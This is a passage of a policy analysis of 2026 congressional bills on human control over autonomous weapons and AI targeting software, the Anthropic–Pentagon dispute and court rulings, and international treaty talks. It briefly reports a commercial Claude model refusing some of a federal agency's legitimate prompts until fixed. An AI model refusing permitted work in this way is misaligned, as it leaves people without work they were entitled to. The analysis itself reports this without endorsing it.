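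The 18–9 committee vote that Breaking Defense reported is weak evidence that Republican senators would vote for the human-control rules in a separate bill, because it also covered $1.14 trillion in spending, a new combatant command and limits on share buybacks by contractors. The trade publication MeriTalk describes a week of closed-door sessions, so outsiders can't tell whether Republicans argued for the rules, traded them for something else or paid them little attention.

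The rules were also easy for supporters of autonomous weapons to accept, since they keep the Pentagon's standard and urge the Pentagon to use more autonomy. Some Republicans may have cared more about Congress's authority than about these weapons. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets the House and Senate bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of military leaders.

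### Schiff's rule for lost communications

Of the six bills, the one from Schiff, a California Democrat, deals most directly with jamming. It would bar an unmanned weapon that loses its communications from selecting and attacking targets that a human operator had not already selected. The directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons from 2012 to 2023. Schiff's bill would extend the rule to autonomous weapons, which would remove the main military reason for building them.

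Schiff's bill would also hold a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. This is sensible, but the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a general on another continent with no knowledge of the strike. It would be better to hold accountable the officer who chose where the weapon would search and for how long.

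The Pentagon would have to review every covered weapon already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that it could not confirm as compliant. No other text has a penalty this severe. But the same passage also calls for the Pentagon to justify the "continued use" of those weapons while it fixes them, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon would have to stop using them.

The exemptions have a similar problem. One covers defenses against rockets and missiles when there is too little time for a person to approve each shot, as long as no death or serious injury is foreseeable. The next item on the list is "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defenses against enemy drones, but the words could be read as partly exempting American drones, including some that the rule on jamming is meant to restrain.

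### Gillibrand's ban

Unlike the directive, Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using an autonomous weapon unless it fell under a listed exception. The exceptions cover supervised defenses of bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, weapons that intercept surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment. The bill also confirms that semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are permitted. Even these weapons would need the secretary to certify that they had passed legal review and realistic tests.

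The Pentagon could field anything else only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. A joint resolution is a law, so this avoids the constitutional weakness in the Coons–Reed exemption. The Pentagon's request would have to explain why semi-autonomous weapons could not do the job and how the weapon would tell fighters from civilians. Senators could not filibuster the motion to begin debate, and debate could last no more than ten hours. Permission would expire after three years.

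Requiring an act of Congress for each new kind of weapon would give the public's representatives a real decision. It would also put technical questions before 535 politicians, most of whom could not evaluate the test data. A president who wanted the weapon would still need votes in a closely divided Congress. Gillibrand also leaves out the directive's exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. An autonomous gun on a drone boat would therefore need an act of Congress, while the same gun on a crewed ship would not, even though the risk to bystanders might be the same.

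The bill covers software that recommends targets in more detail than the other Democratic bills do. An official at the level of under secretary or above would have to approve the software in writing. The person responsible for its use would need training on how it fails, the "practical ability" to override it and, where feasible, access to the information behind its recommendations. The incident reports that Gillibrand's bill would require from AI contractors cover stolen models, tampered data and dangerous model behavior, but not attacks on the wrong target. They would be due within 72 hours or seven days.

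### The House committee's instruction

In the Republican-led House Armed Services Committee, the cyber subcommittee proposed Section 1513, whose title describes it as an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The Arms Control Association says the resulting provision directs the Pentagon to revise its own policy and consider many of the issues in the Senate draft, but is less detailed and leaves more to the department's discretion.

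The House provision goes further than the directive in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the guidelines would have to cover software that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The covered uses include planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (choosing the right munition for a target). Maven fits that description. The House committee identified the software that mattered in the Minab strike more precisely than most of the stricter bills did, but it left Hegseth to write the rules.

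### What the bipartisan bill requires

The main clause of Beyer's four-page *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an intentionally lethal purpose. Because of the word "or", the Pentagon could satisfy it without requiring anyone to approve a strike. The bill does not define oversight, and an officer who follows a munition's planned search area on a map is arguably exercising it. The clause also applies to the decision to use a system, which a commander could make once, before launch.

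The bill's sponsors describe a stricter requirement than its text contains. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a press release from the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, Beyer said the bill would ensure "a human decision-maker always remains in the loop". If the sponsors want to require human approval of every lethal attack, they could delete the words "oversight" and "or" from the text.

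The rule on second sources is stronger. For five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" using a secondary source or data not generated exclusively by AI. Nobody can verify a vehicle that a munition picks out after losing its link, so the rule would seem to bar the jammed munition from attacking during those five years. The Pentagon might reply that the commander verified the target before launch by checking aerial photographs of tanks in the valley. The bill doesn't define "target", so either reading is possible.

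The same rule might not have protected the school in Minab. An outdated database entry made by people is not exclusively the work of AI, so an officer who compared Maven's recommendation with that entry could claim to have complied. The bill would work better if it required a recent source that the software had not already used.

The bill gives no reason for the five-year limit, which may reflect an expectation that the software will improve. It also includes no procedure for checking whether the software has improved. The only required report is due after one year and must describe how far the rules "prevented or delayed" the use of force. The bill doesn't require the Pentagon to count the mistakes that a second source caught, so Congress would learn about the rule's drawbacks but not necessarily its benefits.

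The exemption for missile defense is broad, covering any "United States missile defense system" and other defenses against missiles and munitions fired at the United States or its forces. Missile defense needs some exemption, because a ship's crew can't look for a second source in 20 seconds. But the wording also seems to cover Patriot when it fires at an aircraft with people aboard, and Patriot has killed allied and American aircrew. The sponsors could limit the exemption to targets the crew has good reason to think are unmanned.

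Barrett, an Army veteran, said in the press release that AI should never make "life-or-death decisions" and that the bill sets limits while letting the military keep "leading the world in technological innovation". Many Republicans could accept that case, but the bill has one Republican sponsor and is not yet a cause of the American right. The groups that endorsed it in the release, Council for a Livable World, Common Defense and Win Without War, all lean left or campaign for arms control.

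### The texts compared

| Text and sponsors | Exemptions and waivers | Records and incident reports | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons–Reed (two Democrats) | Ten exemptions; officials can waive an updated legal review | Yearly report to Congress until 2037 | Committees can object to unsupervised weapons |
| Senate committee (Republican majority, mostly Democratic text) | Probably close to Coons–Reed | Target records and an incident database | Test office must check that weapons work |
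| Kelly–Subramanyam (two Democrats) | Supervised interceptors; several rules depend on the weapon's design | Target records, an incident database and twice-yearly reports | No unsupervised weapon without the test director's certificate |
| Schiff (one Democrat) | Some urgent defenses that endanger nobody | Target records, an incident database and twice-yearly reports | Pentagon must stop using weapons that don't comply |
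| Gillibrand (one Democrat) | Listed defenses; Congress can approve other weapons by name | Logs of system use; contractors report security incidents | Ban on weapons outside the exceptions |
| House committee (Republican majority) | Pentagon decides | Pentagon decides | Duty to update the policy |
| Beyer (two Democrats, one Republican) | Missile defense and other interceptors | One report after a year | None specified |

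None of the bills creates a criminal offence or lets victims sue. Enforcement would depend on Congress noticing a violation and being willing to cut off money, so the reports and records are more important than they look.

The next table shows how the texts apply to a munition that keeps searching for targets after the enemy jams it, a ship's gun that fires at missiles while its crew watches, and an officer who approves a list of targets that software produced.

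| Text | Jammed munition | Ship's gun | Software-made target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons–Reed | Allowed only with the special exemption | Exempt | Allowed; the software probably needs a review |
| Senate committee | Uncertain | Probably exempt | Allowed, with better records |
| Kelly–Subramanyam | Allowed if the test director certifies it | Allowed | Allowed; the officer should see how the software reached its results |
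| Schiff | Forbidden | Exempt | Allowed; mostly outside the bill |
| Gillibrand | Forbidden unless Congress approves it by name | Allowed once the secretary certifies it | Allowed with senior approval |
| House committee | Pentagon decides | Pentagon decides | Pentagon decides |
| Beyer | Probably forbidden for five years | Exempt | Allowed; needs a second source for five years |

The sponsors disagree most about the munition. Schiff would forbid it to choose a target, Gillibrand would require Congress to vote on it, and Kelly would leave the decision to a tester. Nearly all of them would allow the ship's gun. Even Gillibrand's ban permits it, which suggests that the long-running argument about defensive weapons is close to settled in Congress.

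Under every bill, the officer with the target list could legally spend only 20 seconds on each target. Several bills would require better information or records, but none sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Schiff's bill comes closest, with a clause under which testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment. Changing "may" to "shall" would make that examination mandatory, which would have a large practical effect.

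The bills also leave unclear how much of this software they cover. Schiff's bill applies to weapon systems and exempts programs whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. Coons–Reed covers AI capabilities but exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", and lawyers could use that exemption to exclude Maven. Beyer's bill applies to any "artificial intelligence-enabled system" but doesn't define the term. If Congress wants to prevent another Minab, it should name software that recommends targets, as Gillibrand's bill and the House committee's provision do.

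### From the House vote to the December text

The House passed its version of the defense act on July 22. The next day senators withdrew a motion to start debating a defense bill, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. When the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released negotiated language on December 8, they called it the product of the House-passed bill and the bill their committee had reported in June. This suggests that the full Senate never passed its own version. If so, only the committee has voted on its bill's rules on human judgment.

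Several provisions on autonomy did reach the U.S. House of Representatives text of December 8, including section 113 on defenses against small drones, section 226 on unmanned surface vessels and section 241 on formations built around drones. Section 113 began as a House Armed Services Committee proposal that would have required the Army secretary to set standards for such defenses. Judging by their titles, all three sections concern the use of autonomy, and none sets a rule on who must approve an attack. Section 212, which also survived, covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Depending on its details, it could help outsiders judge how well these weapons perform.

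The fate of the human-control rules is still uncertain. The surviving provisions come from the first two titles of the act, which cover procurement and research. The House committee numbered its policy update section 1513, and Coons and Reed wrote their rules as an addition to the laws on acquisition. Both measures would normally appear in a later title, so their absence from the first two does not show that they were dropped.

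If the negotiators kept the Senate committee's language, the Pentagon would have to build supervision, records and an incident database into its programs, and no defense secretary could drop those duties without Congress's approval. The House language would require a new policy but let Hegseth write nearly all of it, much as President Trump's June memorandum already does. Negotiators sometimes remove a provision from the bill and put a milder version in the accompanying explanatory statement. The Pentagon usually takes such statements seriously, but it can ignore them more easily than a statute.

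### Arguments against a law

The administration mainly objects that a law is unnecessary because the Pentagon says it already complies with Slotkin's limits. If that were true, a law would barely restrict the military and would help keep a future secretary from abandoning those limits. But the directive does not require a person in the loop, and the Pentagon is requesting billions of dollars for weapons that can work despite jamming. It seems more likely that officials want to keep an option that some of these bills would take away.

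The Arms Control Association reports that in January Hegseth ordered AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This policy also strengthens the case for legislation, because what the law forbids matters much more if the law is the only limit on how the military uses AI. An official who believes elected leaders should set these limits can't easily object when Congress sets them.

Rules could also become outdated within months, as Senator Mike Rounds has warned, and Congress rarely amends a law that fast. This is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute. It is a weaker argument against requirements to test weapons, keep records and report failures, which would still make sense as software improves. Sponsors can also give rules an end date, as Beyer did with the second source and Gillibrand with each approval.

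Congress has used the defense act to ban a type of weapon before. In 1993 it prohibited research that could lead to the production of new low-yield nuclear weapons, and it repealed the ban ten years later. This history supports both sides of the debate over writing human control into law, because the ban outlasted a change of administration but a later Congress was still able to repeal it.

Defense companies argue that limits could make war less humane. Palmer Luckey, who founded the drone maker Anduril, has asked what is so moral about a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. The comparison is fair, since every text that lists exemptions for simple weapons exempts mines while regulating smarter weapons. But it is an argument for better software, and the military can only know its software is better by testing it. Luckey's point is therefore a far stronger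 objection to Gillibrand's ban than to Kelly's certificate.

Enemies could also learn from a public law how American weapons behave. If Schiff's rule passed, an enemy would know that jamming an American munition stops it from choosing a new target, and would have a strong reason to buy more jammers. This seems to be the best military argument against that clause. A search limit that the Pentagon sets separately for each weapon and keeps secret would reveal much less.

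A president might also claim that such laws interfere with the commander in chief's powers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, so rules on what the Pentagon may buy and how it must test weapons have strong constitutional support. A law that told a commander which tank to attack would be much more vulnerable to challenge. Requiring human approval of each lethal strike falls between the two, closer to a general rule than to a battlefield order.

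### Criticism that the texts are too weak

In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the Senate's efforts but find that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 act in its *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Arms Control Association says the Senate draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

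Sofia Guerra of Win Without War warned about failures caused by "bad data or rubber-stamp approvals" when she endorsed Beyer's bill. That is a good description of what seems to have gone wrong at Minab, but the bill does little to prevent rubber-stamp approvals, because an officer could check a second source as hastily as the first.

The Senate draft is weak mainly because it does not define how much human judgment is enough. No single number would suit every weapon, but Congress could require the Pentagon to set limits on search time, search area and error rates for each one and send them to the defense committees in a classified report. The Pentagon would have to file a new report before raising any limit. It could still adjust the limits and keep them classified, and Congress would at least know what "appropriate" human judgment meant for each weapon.

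## Whether AI companies may restrict military use of their models

Until Congress sets limits on military AI, AI companies can try to write limits into their Pentagon contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so, and in February 2026 it refused to drop two of those limits, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration then tried to cut the company off from the government and the defense industry. Federal courts have disagreed about whether that was legal.

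### What a supplier can forbid and enforce

Customers who buy access to an AI model normally accept a usage policy that lists prohibited uses. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

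The military gets Claude mostly through other companies' platforms, and those companies also agree to the policy. National security users have a special version, Claude Gov. Once Claude Gov runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read what users ask, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. The court concluded that the policy is a "purely contractual limit".

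If the military breached Anthropic's restrictions on use, the company would probably hear about it only from a contractor, a leak or a news report. It could then complain, end the agreement or sue, but it could not remove the model from a classified network or undo a strike. Its best leverage would be to withhold the next version. Engineers update Claude by replacing the whole model with a newly trained one, not by patching it like ordinary software, so a military that lost its supplier would be left with an ageing model.

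A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even where the company cannot see how the model is used. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's two limits were built into its models' safeguards as well as its contracts. However, a model may also refuse requests it should answer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A commander would reasonably worry about this happening during an operation. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which should catch many unwanted refusals but probably not all.

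The limit on weapons covered less than the public argument suggested. An officer could still have Claude rank targets and then approve each one within seconds. The limit would also have little effect on a loitering munition that loses its radio link, because small drones usually run a much smaller program than Claude, built to recognise vehicles. It would matter most for software that commands many drones from a distance.

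### From the January order to the ban

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon wanted permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

Hegseth made that demand a general rule on January 9, 2026. In a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means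 that a model doesn't behave as people intend.

The January 3 raid in Venezuela, in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid, and the government has not identified anything the company did to stop it.

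On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

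Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said on February 26 that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei refused the same day. The company said the Pentagon's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use (Fortune, 2026).

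At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

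The formal decision followed on March 3 and was narrower, excluding Anthropic from work on national security systems. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael called the company a "hostile party". The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." His message is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage American operations, though he may have thought the right contract would remove the danger. The two sides did not reach a deal. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

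### Whether the objection was to bad weapons or to all such weapons

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the limit on mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds, because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but would need safeguards that do not yet exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

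Pope Leo and the faith leaders who wrote to Congress would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake, whereas Amodei's objection would no longer apply once models and safeguards were good enough. Anthropic is therefore closer to the Pentagon than to the religious critics, because Directive 3000.09 also forbids fielding an autonomous weapon that fails its tests. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree over who decides when the technology is ready.

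The government didn't dispute in court that language models can make mistaken judgments, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. But Amodei's statement named no error rate or test that would satisfy Anthropic, so the Pentagon could not tell what would lift the limit. Anthropic also had moral reasons, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That gave Hegseth some grounds for calling its reasons ideological, though the company could still be right about its product's faults.

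### The two court cases

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
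| Decision | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, suspended the government's measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful in August. Lin noted that the Pentagon had abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and in his memo Michael attributed much of that distrust to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the measures were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also noted that federal agencies were discussing new work with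 Anthropic on Mythos, a later model, while the government was calling the company a security risk.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It compared "financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, at the same hearing, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

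Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas, both Trump appointees, upheld the designation in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Katsas wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions did not matter. He also found it insufficient that Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber".

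Katsas's point about new versions is fair, since tests before deployment may miss a change in behaviour, but it applies equally to every other company that trains such models. Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. Her interpretation of sabotage risk seems more natural, because the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits from the start and had agreed to them. Under the majority's interpretation, a replacement supplier that insisted on similar terms could face the same designation.

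The two courts' findings on free speech conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth barred contractors from unrelated business with the company, a ban that was part of the San Francisco case. Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in place. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major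 cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks. The parts it published let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because this clause defers to the Pentagon's directive, it adds little to the department's existing rules.

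OpenAI also relied on technical limits, saying it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. The cloud requirement would stop the military from using a model aboard a jammed munition, which cannot reach a data centre, but it would be less of an obstacle to software that commands a swarm over a working link. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, but the description fits the contract clause better than the cloud requirement.

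xAI, Elon Musk's company, reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard in February, before Anthropic's deadline. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, describe plans to put its Grok model on both classified and unclassified networks. Google reportedly agreed in April to any lawful government purpose. Its contract is said to discourage the use of its models in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, while giving Google no power to veto lawful operations. Neither company appears to have published its full terms, so outsiders cannot check these accounts.

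The pressure on suppliers now extends beyond one company. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, President Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its AI policies. A supplier that refuses a use may therefore put all its federal contracts at risk.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but the public has no such control over a technology executive. A military with a dozen AI suppliers would also struggle to plan around a dozen sets of rules. Michael said in a court declaration that in December Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time. No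 commander could depend on that in battle.

But refusing to supply a product for one purpose is different from vetoing an operation. Amodei accepted that the military "makes military decisions" and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. In 2018, Google let its contract for Project Maven lapse after thousands of employees protested, and the Pentagon found other companies to do the work.

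The democratic argument would be much stronger if a few companies made all the best models and imposed the same limits, because their terms would work like a law nobody had voted for. That did not happen in 2026, because Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's general standard.

Suppliers also know things about their products that buyers may not. Manufacturers often tell customers what a machine cannot safely do, and the Pentagon is less able to find such limits itself since it halved its independent test office. But a company that makes a general-purpose model knows less than the military about the weapon, the battlefield and the alternatives. As a compromise, the supplier could declare its model unfit for a use and decline responsibility for that use. Officials could overrule the warning only after documenting their own tests. This would address a supplier's concerns about reliability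 but not its moral objections.

The Pentagon's promise to stay within the law offers some protection, since the law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks regardless of a weapon's software. But no American statute requires a person to approve each strike, so "any lawful use" includes a munition that searches a valley for targets after losing contact with its operator, if officials approve the weapon. According to DW, Parnell said publicly that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. That statement does not rule out such a munition, because the commander who launches it is involved.

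Parnell and Amodei also seem to mean different things by surveillance, so their statements about it may both be correct. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Amodei replied that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

If the Pentagon has no interest in either use, it would have given up little by promising not to pursue them. It can fairly reply that it does not want to negotiate every use with every supplier. Congress could address both concerns by writing the limits into law, as several of the 2026 bills would do.

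### Reactions in each party

Trump and Hegseth rejected both the limits and Anthropic's right to insist on them. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the D.C. Circuit's April order "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Most Republican voters who took a side also backed Hegseth.

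Some Republicans objected to how the administration treated Anthropic. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was not running for re-election, called the Pentagon's conduct unprofessional and asked why it was arguing in public with an important supplier. He also said officials should listen when a company turns down business because it fears the consequences. Roger Wicker and Mitch McConnell, the senior Republicans on defense policy and defense spending, reportedly joined Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons in a private letter urging the two sides to settle. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

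People could oppose the punishment without supporting the limits. The libertarian Cato Institute joined free speech groups in another brief for Anthropic, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objects that the September decision leaves every contractor less certain about what counts as a risk (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). Its members have an interest in that question whether or not they would sell software for autonomous weapons. By contrast, more than 100 Google workers supported the limits and asked their company to adopt similar ones.

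Democrats more often defended the company and its limits on military use. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, accused the Pentagon of bullying a leading American company and called for binding rules on AI in national security. No prominent Democrat seems to have taken the Pentagon's side. But the bill that Coons and Reed wrote in response would have Congress set the rules and does not give AI companies a right to set their own. The two senators are closer to Hegseth on whether elected officials should have the last word than their criticism of him suggests.

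## International limits and the American position on a treaty

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, and every American administration since then has opposed a new binding ban. The administrations have differed more over voluntary rules. President Biden's diplomats wrote a set and recruited other countries to endorse it, while the second Trump administration has voted against United Nations resolutions that might lead to a treaty.

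### What the existing texts can make states do

Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its five protocols set the rules for particular weapons, and each binds only the states that join it. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

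In 2019 the members adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that governments should consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring them. The principles have no legal force. They also do not specify what a person must do before a weapon attacks, which is probably why Russia and the first Trump administration could both accept them.

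A group of government experts, which has met under the CCW since 2017, drafts more detailed text. In 2023 it produced what the ICRC called "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations". In a 2025 draft, the group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgement", with the campaigners' preferred word, "control". In August 2026 the ICRC considered the latest draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty.

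The group agreed on its report in early September. Nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A shared definition is useful after 12 years of talks, but the rest of the report had become weaker. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls it "heavily watered-down". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

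The United States wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and the State Department issued the final version in November 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. Much of it resembles Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2024.

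| Text | Who decides on it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| A new CCW protocol | CCW members, by consensus | Would bind states that join it; none exists for autonomous weapons |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | CCW members, by consensus | None |
| Expert group's text, 2026 | The group, by consensus | None; it is raw material for a later agreement |
| General Assembly resolutions | All UN members, by majority vote | None; they are recommendations |
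| Red Cross proposal | The ICRC | None unless states write it into a treaty |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Each government that chooses to endorse it | None |

Nonbinding texts can still change what armies do, since officials may write them into training and contracts. But a government can abandon them without breaking the law, and none of those in the table provides for inspectors.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

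Most proposals now combine a ban on some autonomous weapons with rules for the rest. The narrowest ban covers weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as a munition that cannot tell a tank from a bus. The Red Cross would also ban every autonomous weapon that targets people. One of its experts said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

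The difference matters for the loitering munition because its makers could change its targets and mission with new software. The table applies each proposal's general rules to four versions of the munition.

| Version of the munition | Narrow ban plus rules for the rest | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps learning after launch, and nobody can predict what it will attack | Banned | Banned |
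| It hunts soldiers on foot | Banned only if it cannot reliably recognise civilians and soldiers who surrender | Banned |
| It hunts armoured vehicles for ten minutes in an empty valley after losing its link | Allowed within limits on time and area | Not allowed, because nobody can supervise it |
| It hunts armoured vehicles in a busy town for a day | Probably not allowed | Not allowed |

The United States has accepted a version of the two-part structure. In 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing draft articles that would prohibit inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons and set precautions for others. These articles drew on law that already binds armies. Banning weapons that are already unlawful would change very little for the Pentagon, so the dispute is about whether the rules for other autonomous weapons should be new and binding.

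### The General Assembly votes

Supporters of a treaty turned to the General Assembly partly because no state has a veto there. Austria and 43 co-sponsors proposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the ICRC (2024). The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on the subject each autumn since.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | American vote |
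|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161 | 3 | 13 | Not against |
| 2025 | CCW members should complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
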